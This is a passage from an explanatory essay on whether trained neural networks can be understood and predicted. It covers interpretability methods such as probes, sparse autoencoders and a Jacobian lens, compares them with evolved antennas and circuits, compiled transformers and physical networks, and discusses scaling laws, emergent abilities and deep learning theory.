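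The probes detected harmful requests better than the sparse autoencoder's features did, but explained less about the model. This result does not show that the features are meaningless. A sparse autoencoder can find things nobody was looking for, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of what the researcher wants to find. In December 2025 the team described a more pragmatic approach. The team would choose problems that matter for safety, measure progress on them and try simple methods first, rather than aim for a complete account of a network.

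OpenAI researchers tried changing the model instead of the tools. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues described small transformers they had trained with nearly all weights held at zero, so that each neuron was connected to only a few others. The models worked on Python code, where quoted text must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The researchers removed as much of a network as they could without spoiling its performance on such a task. The remaining part was small enough for a person to follow by hand, and smaller than what remained of an ordinary network.

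Training a model to have very few connections is close to how other engineers make devices inspectable. They accept extra cost for a design that divides into parts, and here the training procedure imposes some of that division. However, these models need far more computing to match ordinary ones, and nobody has made a leading language model this way.

### Words that the model does not output

A newer method looks for internal states that correspond to words a model is disposed to output, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) applied it to Anthropic's models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For a given layer, they calculated how much a small change in each activation would alter the model's final layer at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the resulting tables of slopes, called Jacobians, over 1,000 prompts to capture a general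 disposition rather than the effect in one context.

Applying this "Jacobian lens" to the activations produces a ranked list of words. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while concentrating on the value of 3² − 2. The model's output contained only that sentence. But partway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "nine", the intermediate result, in some layers and "seven", the answer, in later ones.

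As with the attribution graphs, the best evidence comes from interventions. The team asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When the team swapped the internal direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

They then divided the internal representation of each concept into the part that the lens can express and the remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance in the activations. Yet swapping that part put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder at the same strength. A small part of the activations can therefore have a large effect on what a model reports.

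What the lens can express makes up at most 10% of the variance in any layer, and much of the model's behaviour depends on the rest. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the part of the activations that the lens can express, the model called a Spanish passage French but went on writing in Spanish, so an auditor who used only the lens would have got the language wrong. The lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in its basic form it can find only concepts that correspond to single tokens. The researchers call it approximate and incomplete.

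Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the expressible part with the brain activity that people can describe and control. That comparison raises questions about consciousness, but engineers can use the lens without answering them.

Anthropic also invited outside comments, published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reports there that he and his collaborators replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another company. The effect is therefore unlikely to be unique to Claude. In the Claude experiments, swapping an intermediate concept, such as the country in a question about its capital, worked better in the middle layers than swapping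 the answer. But on some of the prompts Nanda examined in Qwen, the two swaps worked about equally well, which leaves more room for a simpler explanation.

Nanda expects the lens to help auditors more with thinking of explanations for odd behaviour than with confirming them. He also expects it to miss important things and give many false alarms. He says the lens identifies variables but not the algorithm that computes them. Similarly, a gauge on a factory pipe shows the pressure at that point but not its cause.

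### Donkey Kong transistors

Researchers who interpret a language model cannot look up the right answer, so they may not know when a convincing explanation is wrong. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying a device that people already understood. They applied the methods neuroscientists use on brains to a chip from the 1970s Atari video game system.

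Enthusiasts had already dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors are connected. Their simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording used it to simulate the chip starting Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They therefore had complete data and could change anything in the simulation, much as developers can with a trained model.

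Jonas and Kording first disabled one transistor at a time in a simulated microprocessor running three video games, as neuroscientists study damage to parts of the brain. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Others were necessary for only one game. The transistors form simple circuits such as adders, and a game fails to start if it needs a damaged circuit. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that a transistor necessary only for Donkey Kong is specialized for that game.

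Other methods gave similarly misleading results. The activity of a few transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five shown as examples directly controls brightness. Average activity in regions of the chip showed brain-like rhythms, which were by-products of the computation. A statistical method for detecting influence between regions correctly showed that the registers, where the chip holds numbers, affect the accumulator, where it collects results. But when the chip ran the game Pitfall, the method missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

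The methods did find some real structure. Clustering the connections picked out transistors that store information, and a technique for summarising the activity of all the transistors found patterns that matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory. But the methods did not point toward the account that engineering students learn, which was the study's standard for judging them. In that account, the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, using registers and adders made of simpler logic circuits.

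In the chip study, complete data did not lead to understanding, although neuroscientists often hope that it will. Open access to a model's weights likewise does not by itself make the model transparent. Being able to intervene on a model easily and exactly is a great advantage, but an intervention that only breaks something may reveal very little. Engineers understand the chip mainly because its designers divided it into modules and recorded what each one does, whereas no such record exists for a trained model.

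Current interpretability research avoids some of the weaknesses that Jonas and Kording identified in their own experiment. Starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once, and they say disabling transistors would have revealed more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. The Dallas prompt comes closer to isolating one operation. Jonas and Kording also say a correct guess about the chip's structure would have been fairly easy to test. The trigonometric algorithm was such a guess about the modular addition network, and it passed detailed tests. Replacing Texas with California also tests a prediction, unlike disabling a transistor.

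Interpretability researchers can also test their methods on networks whose workings they already know. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, published Tracr, a program that converts short human-written programs into the weights of a transformer. Researchers can then check whether a method correctly identifies how the network works. A method that passes could still fail on a trained model, whose computation may be much less tidy.

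### Trust without understanding

Some philosophers argue that people can trust an opaque system without understanding it. In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed computational reliabilism, a theory for simulations that are essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense. It builds on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this view, scientists may rely on a simulation because they have verified and validated it, its results hold up when they vary its assumptions, similar methods have a good record, and experts built it and judge it sound.

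Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain. They had good evidence that it worked, and withholding it until someone found the mechanism would have helped nobody. The philosopher Alex London used such examples in 2019 to argue that doctors should care more about whether a diagnostic system is accurate than about whether anyone can explain it.

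Creel opposes giving up on transparency. She argues that scientists need it to explain their results and to detect artifacts, which are unwanted results that come from the system rather than the world. Her examples include the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists keep only about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second. Some have considered letting neural networks choose which ones to keep. If a network discarded an important kind of collision, it would also discard the evidence of its mistake. The physicists could keep a random sample of the rejected collisions, but a very rare kind might never appear in it.

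Another of her examples supports both sides. Cosmologists ran the same calculation on two established software packages and found small differences, which led them to coding errors that the field had not noticed. They detected the problem by comparing outputs, as a reliabilist would recommend, but they needed readable code to find the cause and correct it.

A good record can also support the wrong conclusion. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a case from an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but a system that learned readable rules from the same data produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the predictions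 to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients, since it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody had noticed.

A reliabilist can correctly answer that the network had a record of predicting deaths under the usual treatment but no record of choosing the treatment. However, the researchers noticed this difference because of a readable rule. Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the generality problem. To say that a process is reliable, one must first specify the process and the range of cases. For example, the trained controller's record at ordinary temperatures does not show how hot the tank can get before the controller becomes unreliable.

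The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Durán and Formanek count verification and expert judgement among the grounds for trust, and both usually require some knowledge of how a system works. Anyone who trusts a model because of an attribution graph must also trust the method that produced the graph, and the evidence for that method is its record in intervention tests.

Reliabilism seems right that understanding is not always necessary. A long record of success may be enough if conditions stay the same and someone can check the outputs. Understanding becomes more valuable when conditions change. Vane's discovery, for example, also explained why a painkiller should irritate the stomach and make people bleed more easily. An engineer who knows that the relief valve depends on melting wax can warn a factory not to use it in a solvent that would attack the capsule, even if nobody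 has tried it. To give a similar warning about a language model, its developers would need to know what its answers depend on across a class of prompts. The Dallas experiment established this only for one question and a few variations on it.

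## Does the difference lie in the medium or in the training?

The maker of the relief valve can warn a factory about a solvent because the valve is a physical object and somebody chose its parts for known reasons. A language model is software, and its weights were set by training. A few unusual cases help show which difference matters more. Some are physical devices produced by an automatic search, and others are neural networks whose weights were derived from a program that somebody wrote.

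### An antenna that nobody drew

In March 2006 NASA launched three small satellites for a mission called Space Technology 5 (ST5). One of their antennas looks like a bent paper clip, and its shape came from an evolutionary algorithm. This kind of algorithm scores a set of random candidates, then makes new ones by copying the better candidates with random changes and mixing their parts. Unlike gradient descent, it doesn't calculate slopes, but both methods produce something that scores well without any record of why each part is there.

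*Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) describes the first version. Each candidate was a list of commands, such as adding a wire of a given length or turning by a given angle. A simulator calculated how strong the antenna's signal would be in each direction. To allow for imprecise manufacture, the algorithm scored each candidate several times with small random errors in its angles and wire thickness, and kept only the worst score.

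The best candidate had four identical branching arms. Its list of instructions contains runs of up to a dozen turns where two would have sufficed, and Lohn and colleagues doubt that an expert would have produced its "organic-looking" shape. But the requirements were all numerical, and a prototype met them in NASA's test chamber, except for a slightly high reading for reflected signal, which the team blamed on the test equipment.

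Then NASA changed the orbit, and the antenna also had to work in the direction straight above it. Linden, Hornby and colleagues explain that a four-armed antenna could not do this because its symmetry leaves no signal in that direction. They changed the search to a single arm without branches and set the target signal 2 decibels, or 58%, above the score's minimum. Within a month they had a new antenna, which passed its tests and flew.

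The engineers could reason like this about a shape they had not designed because the laws of electromagnetism apply to a wire regardless of why it is bent. Because the antenna is at most about four wavelengths wide, wave theory also limits how quickly its signal can change with direction. A grid with 5° steps has about 1,200 points in the required range, few enough to measure.

### A circuit that depended on its chip

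Another search produced a physical device that was much harder to predict. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a chip made of small circuits, called cells, whose connections a computer can change. The evolved circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use 100 cells but had no clock. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds.

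Thompson started with 50 random settings of the 1,800 bits that control those cells. He had a computer load each setting onto the real chip, play five half-second bursts of each tone, and score the setting by how much the average output voltage differed between the tones. The best setting in the first generation gave 5 volts whatever the input. The last unwanted spikes disappeared after about 4,100 generations, and the whole run took two to three weeks.

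To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values. Fixing all but 32 of the cells made no difference. A few of those 32 had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet fixing them made the circuit work worse, in one case much worse. Thompson suggested that they influenced neighbouring cells through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appears on a circuit diagram.

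Temperature also affected the circuit. Thompson reports perfect behaviour over the 10 °C range that occurred during the run, but when he put a 60-watt bulb near the chip or opened the windows on a cool evening, the output for one of the tones briefly flickered to the wrong voltage. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) makes the circuit sound more fragile than it was by saying that it worked only in the temperature conditions of the lab. Moving the circuit to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%, and 100 more generations of search restored the score.

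Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, applied the method to modern chips and evolved a circuit that produces pulses at a set rate. The circuit gave no output on two of three other chips of the same model and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency enormously until the output stopped. Whitley and colleagues also designed a simple oscillator by hand, and it ran on all four chips at frequencies within 6% of one another. The chips therefore differed slightly, but only the evolved circuit stopped working because of those differences. The comparison covers only one circuit of each kind, and the two had different tasks.

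Engineers who later analysed the tone circuit never fully explained it. A digital simulation of it did not work, and neither did a copy built from separate chips. But the engineers did show that all its cells settle into a fixed state whenever the input goes high, so the circuit is very unlikely to malfunction suddenly after months of normal operation, even though nobody knows exactly how it measures time.

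The antenna and the tone circuit are both hardware produced by automated search, so neither the medium nor the origin can explain why one was so much easier to predict. The main difference is how people set up the search. Every candidate antenna was a wire that the simulator could analyse, and a candidate scored low if small manufacturing errors would spoil it. The tone circuit's score depended only on its output in one corner of one chip. Thompson notes that human designers divide a circuit into parts and restrict how the parts interact, because otherwise they could not work out what it would do. He deliberately left out those restrictions. To make future circuits more robust, he proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, much as a developer might add night photographs to a self-driving car's training data.

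### Designed software that is hard to follow

People can also write programs that no single person understands. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has more than 30 million lines. Reading one line per second without a break would take nearly a year. That is far less than the 7,000 years it would take to read the weights of Qwen3-235B, but still too long for someone deciding whether a small change is safe.

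Old code can cause failures that its owners did not foresee. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital put new code on only seven of its eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had controlled a function the firm stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, the switch turned the old function back on. It sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market, and the firm lost more than 400 million dollars in about 45 minutes.

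Investigators could afterwards identify the old function, the reused switch and the server that lacked the update, and could discover the purpose or history of each. Deleting the old function would have prevented the loss. Large written programs are hard to understand as a whole, but people can usually understand the piece that failed once they know where to look.

### A transformer compiled from a program

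A neural network need not be opaque if a compiler produces its weights from a written program. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiled network that calculates, at each position in a text, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "xacx", it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

The compiler translates each step of the program separately. One layer marks each letter with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if it is not, and an attention layer then averages the marks up to each position. Of the 14 numbers the model carries for each letter, 12 represent the input, one holds the mark and one holds the average. No number represents more than one quantity, so an inspector can work out which step of the program a weight serves.

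Lindner and colleagues then used gradient descent to compress two of their compiled models. They froze the original weights and trained only a table that squeezed the numbers for each letter into a smaller set. The training penalised differences from the original model's final output and from the outputs of its individual layers. The compressed models dropped features that the task did not need and kept less important ones in superposition, where they shared numbers with other features.

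This comparison is unusually clean because the medium, the task and the underlying program stayed the same. The model became harder to read once an optimiser had to fit it into less space. But the researchers imposed that limit on purpose, and a person who compressed the model by hand might have made it just as hard to read.

### Training a physical device

Researchers have also trained physical devices directly. *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (Wright and Onodera, 2021) demonstrates this with an optical, a mechanical and an electrical system. In a physical neural network, training adjusts the settings of a device, and the device's response replaces some of the arithmetic in an ordinary network. For example, the device might be a metal plate shaken by a signal that encodes both the input and the adjustable settings.

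Gradient descent needs slopes, which nobody can measure directly on a vibrating plate. Wright and Onodera solve this with physics-aware training, which takes the output from the real device and the slopes from a computer model of it. According to *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (2024), the model only has to be approximately right.

Suppose the computer model is y = wx, the real device gives y = 1.1wx, and the right output at x = 1 is 2. Training on the computer model alone sets w to 2, so the device outputs 2.2. Physics-aware training compares the measured output, 1.1w, with 2 and stops changing w when they are equal, at w ≈ 1.82. The computer model's slopes are about 9% too small, but they have the right sign, so w still moves in the right direction.

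The setting now suits this particular device. A second device that gives 0.95wx would output about 1.73 with the same w. This dependence on one device is milder than the tone circuit's dependence on its chip, and it comes from the feature that makes the method work. Physics also explains less here than for the relief valve. An engineer may know exactly how the plate vibrates and still not know why one set of trained settings makes it classify inputs correctly.

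### What each difference explains

The table compares these cases with the devices on the tank. "Search" includes evolutionary algorithms and gradient descent. Several entries are judgements about a typical example.

| Case | Medium | Origin | Known sensitivity bound | Stated specification | Readable structure | Narrow task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valve | Physical | Design | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
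| ST5 antenna | Physical | Search | Yes, from wave theory | Yes | Shape, but no reasons for it | Yes |
| Tone circuit | Physical | Search | No | Yes, for two tones | Partly, after long analysis | Yes |
| Physical neural network | Physical | Search | Depends on the device | Mostly examples | No | Yes |
| Tank control program | Software | Design | No, but it jumps at known readings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
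| Large old codebase | Software | Design | No | Partly | In pieces | Usually not |
| Compiled transformer | Software | Design | Calculable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trained tank controller | Software | Search | Calculable | Yes | Only if very small | Yes |
| Large language model | Software | Search | None that is useful | Partly | Small parts so far | No |

The antenna lacks recorded reasons as much as the language model does, so this lack comes from the search. A search can also make a device depend on anything that its score does not discourage. The tone circuit depended on interference between neighbouring cells. The network that predicted deaths from pneumonia probably depended on the hospitals' habit of sending asthma patients straight to intensive care. Engineers can reduce such dependence by changing the score, but only for conditions they think to include.

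Software creates a different problem, because no physical law limits what a program does between two tested inputs. But people can copy software exactly, which is a large advantage. A developer who has tested a trained model on one computer can run the same function on another, apart from rounding, whereas Thompson had to test his circuit again after moving it to another part of the same chip. In this respect a trained model is easier to know than a trained physical device, although all its copies share its faults.

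The missing specification and the missing sensitivity bound have more to do with size and breadth of use. The old codebase lacks a complete specification and a useful bound even though people wrote every line, while the small trained controller can have both. The range of possible inputs also matters. The antenna has about 1,200 directions to check at each of two frequencies, whereas a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts.

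### Are the cases too small?

A critic could object that a bent wire, a circuit of 32 cells and a program that counts the letter "x" reveal nothing about a model with hundreds of billions of weights. Lindner and colleagues call their compiled models "not necessarily realistic", and these models are far less compact than trained ones.

The objection is right that neither the antenna nor the compiled transformer shows that a large language model could be made equally predictable. The antenna shows that engineers can sometimes rely on a device that nobody designed in detail, and the compiled transformer shows that a neural network can be readable, but some difficulties may appear only when training, size and breadth of use occur together. A direct test would need a designed neural network with the abilities of a language model, and nobody knows how to write one.

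Small size does not weaken the negative results in the same way. Engineers could not fully explain a circuit of 32 cells, even though they could heat it, rewire it and repeat any test. The compression experiment is also relevant to larger models. It made a model harder to interpret by giving it less room for its features, and language models probably face much more of this pressure, if Elhage and colleagues are right that such models have far more features to represent than neurons.

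## Predicting a system before it is built

Thompson's search took thousands of generations to produce a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. An electrical engineer could separate the same tones with a resistor and a capacitor, and calculate the result before buying either. If the signal passes through a resistor R and the engineer takes the output across a capacitor C, the fraction that gets through is

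1/√(1 + (2πfRC)²)

where f is the frequency. With 5,000 ohms and 10 nanofarads, 95% of the low tone gets through and 30% of the high one. Cheap parts may be 10% off. In the worst combinations, the low tone comes out between 93% and 97% and the high tone between 25% and 37%, so a detector that switches at 60% will work with any such parts.

Before a beam is built, structural engineers can use the cantilever formula to predict how far it will bend under a load. They still need to measure the stiffness of steel, but they can do that once on a small sample and use the result for beams of any shape, including shapes nobody has built.

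Before training a neural network, developers can also estimate how much computation the training will take. It takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²³ operations. From that total, developers can estimate how long the run will take and what the electricity will cost, but they can't predict the model's answers.

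Theorists used to hope that a network's design would at least determine how well it does on new data. They had theorems showing, roughly, that if a type of model can represent only a limited variety of functions, then a model of that type that fits enough examples will do nearly as well on new cases. The LessWrong post *The paper that killed deep learning theory* describes the 2016 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues that ended much of this hope. They gave training images random labels and trained ordinary image classifiers on them in the usual way. On a small set of images, the networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, taking only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as they took to learn the true ones. On ImageNet, one network reproduced 95.2% of its random labels.

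A network trained on random labels can only guess at new images. The same design and training procedure therefore produced a useful classifier from one set of labels and a useless one from another, so any theorem based only on the design and procedure must hold for both. Two numbers, the resistance and the capacitance, determine what the filter does, but a network's behaviour depends as much on its training data as on its design and procedure, and nobody can summarise that data so briefly.

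### Extrapolating the loss

Scaling laws avoid this problem by measuring instead of deriving. Researchers train several small models on the same kind of data and record each one's loss, which for a language model is its average error in predicting the next token. They then fit a curve such as

L(C) = c + aC^(−b)

where C is the amount of computing used in training. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The constants a and b describe how far above that floor the loss starts and how fast it falls.

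Suppose three training runs, each using 100 times as much computing as the one before, end at losses of 3.7, 2.7 and 2.2. The first increase lowered the loss by 1.0 and the second by 0.5. If the formula holds, each further 100-fold increase lowers the loss by half as much as the last, so the next run should reach 1.95 and the one after that about 1.83. The remaining improvements add up to 0.5, so the loss approaches a floor of 1.7. If C is computing measured in multiples of the smallest run, the loss is L = 1.7 + 2C^(−0.15). Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, so a drop from 2.2 to 1.95 raises that token's typical probability from 11% to 14%.

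Small errors grow in such a calculation. If the third run had ended at 2.25 instead of 2.2, perhaps because of a poorly chosen setting, the forecast for the fourth would be 2.05 and the floor would move to 1.88.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes the best-known success. OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a body of the company's own code by fitting a power law plus a constant to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using any results from that run. The final loss was very close to the prediction.

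This kind of planning has since become routine. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) calls scaling laws an established way to plan large training runs from selected smaller experiments. Researchers also use small models to rank candidate collections of training text before they pay for a full-size run. This information is valuable to a developer about to spend heavily on computing. But a user of the tank's controller or of a chatbot wants to know what it will do, and can't learn that from a loss of 1.95.

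### From loss to abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of abilities that were absent in smaller language models but present in larger ones, and called them emergent. On one set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, when scores rose sharply. Someone extrapolating from the smaller versions would have forecast that the larger ones couldn't do arithmetic either.

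Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task requires ten digits in a row and the model's mistakes on different digits are independent. The chance of getting the whole answer right is then the chance of getting one digit right, raised to the tenth power:

| One digit right | All ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
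| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When an answer counts only if every digit is right, a model that improves steadily from 50% to 80% accuracy per digit seems to learn almost nothing, while an improvement from 90% to 99% seems like a new ability. Small tests exaggerate the effect, because a model that is right 0.1% of the time will usually score zero on 100 questions. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities in a large collection of tasks appeared under two ways of scoring, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the improvement looked smooth.

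The scoring explanation accounts for many of the curves, but it doesn't remove the forecasting problem. People who ask for a sum usually want the whole answer to be right. If a task has 100 steps, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it in 13% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it in 37%. A one-point error in forecasting per-step accuracy therefore becomes an error of more than 20 points in forecasting the completion rate. Wei and colleagues had also considered the scoring explanation and thought it incomplete, because they saw jumps on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer.

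On a multiple-choice question, for example, a model that gives the right option a probability of 40% will pick it if the other three have 30%, 20% and 10%, but will pick a wrong option if that option has 50%. The loss on the right option is the same in both cases, so a forecaster also needs to know how the probability of each wrong option will change as models grow. In 2024 Schaeffer and other colleagues identified this dependence on the wrong options as a main reason scores on such tests had been so hard to forecast.

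Even GPT-4's developers had mixed results predicting its abilities. The same technical report describes a fairly accurate forecast of how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing. But it also describes a reversal on a task called hindsight neglect, which asks whether a bet was wise when the outcome went against the odds. Larger models had been doing worse on this task, so extrapolating the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did better.

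Recent studies disagree about how much prediction has improved. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics* reports that accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple function of the training budget, without the need to predict loss first. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that only a minority of scaling laws for particular tasks extrapolate reliably, and an earlier finding that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially in what they can do. Both sides may be right, because a popular benchmark averages over many questions, and a developer who scales up one recipe keeps many things constant that vary between different companies' models.

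*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some tasks improve steadily with scale, some level off and some get worse, and argues that no simple family of curves can fit them all. Its solution is a neural network trained to make the forecasts. Across 66 tasks, this network's predictions of accuracy were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. The improvement is useful, but the network bases its predictions on a model's accuracy earlier in training. This is more like predicting a beam's final sag from its first few minutes under load than from its drawing. The forecaster is also a trained model, and there is no theory for predicting when it will fail.

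Performance is also harder to forecast because it depends on what happens after the main training run. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), fine-tuning often brings out latent abilities, so models trained with similar amounts of computing can perform very differently. Fine-tuning on the tasks in a test can also make scores look more predictable than they would otherwise be. Performance also depends on the prompt, the text a user supplies. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) forecasts performance from the amount of computing used in training and the length of the prompt, and reports that its formula holds for models whose training computing differs by a factor of 1,000.

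All of these studies forecast scores on existing tests, so they cannot reveal an ability or a fault that no test covers.

### A mechanics of learning

A scaling law is a fitted curve, and a theory of training might some day explain its shape. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is emerging, and give five kinds of evidence. They propose the name "learning mechanics" and model the theory on the branches of physics that describe how things move.

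Theorists can often calculate exactly how a network's weights change during training if they remove its nonlinear functions, so that it only multiplies and adds. Such networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first, and ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. Theorists have also made progress by studying idealized networks of infinite width. The internal features of these networks either hardly change during training or adapt to the data, depending on how theorists scale the network's output as the width grows.

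Scaling laws are the main example of the third kind of evidence, simple laws that relate measured averages. The fourth kind concerns the settings developers choose for training. Normally the best step size shrinks as a network gets wider. Under a scaling rule called μP, which came out of the work on infinite width, the best step size stays nearly constant, so developers can tune it on a narrow model and use it on a wide one. The last kind is that networks with different designs often end up alike. For example, image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

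The earlier one-weight model gives an example of a calculation in this field. The slope of its error is 5(w − 2), which changes by 5 for each unit of w. This rate of change is the curvature. A step of size η multiplies w − 2 by 1 − 5η. With η = 0.1, w − 2 halves at each step. With η = 0.4, it changes sign at each step, which is why w alternates between 0 and 4 forever. With a larger η, w moves further from 2 at each step. In general, gradient descent can settle only where the curvature is below 2/η.

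In a network with many weights, the curvature depends on the weights' values. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that in typical networks the largest curvature, or sharpness, rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the step size, and then stays there. Before training begins, a developer can therefore expect the sharpness to level off at about 100 with a step size of 0.02, or about 200 with a step size of 0.01.

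A model with two weights, y = w₂w₁x, shows why the sharpness does not keep rising. Suppose the only data point is (1, 1) and the error is half the squared gap between the model's output and the target. Wherever the model fits perfectly, the sharpness is w₁² + w₂², so it is about 16 at the weights (4, 0.25) and 2 at (1, 1). With a step size η of 0.2, the limit 2/η is 10. If training starts at (4, 0.26), near the sharper solution, the weights swing back and forth and the error grows at first. The swings also make the two weights more equal in size, and after about ten steps they settle near (0.73, 1.38), where the sharpness is 2.4. In a large network, training keeps pushing the sharpness up while the swings push it down, and the two effects balance near 2/η.

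This is a prediction in the engineer's sense because it gives a number that an experiment could prove wrong. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it has limits. It applies when every step uses the whole training set, whereas developers of language models use small batches and more complicated update rules. Nobody can yet explain by calculation why the sharpness rises in realistic networks. The prediction also concerns the shape of the error near the final weights, not the network's outputs. In the example, the two-weight model gives the same outputs at (0.73, 1.38) as at (4, 0.25).

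Simon and colleagues deliberately aim for accurate predictions of averages over many weights and many inputs, rather than guarantees about the worst case. They point out that a map as detailed as the world would be as big as the world and of little use. They leave the question of what a network's internal parts mean to interpretability, which they compare to biology. But the owner of the tank needs to know how hot the liquid can get, and could not work that out from even a perfect prediction of a trained controller's average error.

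Their theory doesn't fully predict averages either. Simon and colleagues say that no existing framework can reliably predict the exponent b of a scaling law from the data and the design. In the cantilever formula, deflection grows with the cube of the length, and the exponent 3 follows from the theory of elasticity. An engineer who had to find that exponent by loading many beams would be much less sure that it held for a beam ten times longer than any tested.

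### What reviewers doubt

In *Quick Paper Review*, LawrenceC finds the case for some theory of deep learning stronger than the case for a broad or useful one. The review says that the field has mostly explained facts people already knew. The main exception is the transfer of settings such as step size, but even the rules for this can come from experiments or very simple models. Engineers told LawrenceC that the theory had not helped them with large language models. LawrenceC also sees no hope of learning mechanics finding the algorithm inside a particular network, let alone auditing the network.

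A few days later LawrenceC took some of this back in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. After more reading, LawrenceC found that μP was part of several years of cumulative work on very wide networks, which had made predictions that experiments confirmed. The post still calls a full theory "far from established". Such a theory would explain why trained networks do well on new data, why some designs work better than others and which features a network will learn. A commenter wrote that μP mostly keeps the numbers inside a network at a stable size and seems unlikely to help with safety. LawrenceC agreed that μP by itself has almost no relevance to safety, but counted it as evidence that theory can produce something useful.

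One commenter on these posts makes a better argument for patience, comparing today's theory with physics before the Second World War. Physicists studying the sun then had an exact account of the hydrogen atom, a few rough approximations and many observations they couldn't explain. The commenter argues that it would have been a mistake to dismiss those tools because none of them explained the sun. LawrenceC replies that by the 1930s physicists knew what the sun was made of and had good reason to think it was powered by turning hydrogen into helium. LawrenceC thinks deep learning theory has only rudimentary equivalents of either. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of large language models to take a long time, and hope that partial theories will be useful before then.

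Another commenter, replying to the first review, notes that behaving like a gas is a very general property, whereas a material's resistance to fatigue can depend on the details of the sample. Loss seems to be a general property. Predicting whether a model will give one dangerous answer among millions of safe ones may be more like predicting where the Comet's cabin would crack. If so, researchers will not be able to predict it from better laws for averages, although those laws could still help them work out which properties are general.

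### Steam engines and propellers

Engineers have sometimes built machines before there was a theory to explain them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712. Sadi Carnot published his analysis of heat engines in 1824, and physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. Simon and colleagues cite steam engines as a precedent for deep learning, because people built the engines by trial and error, and this prompted the science that explained them.

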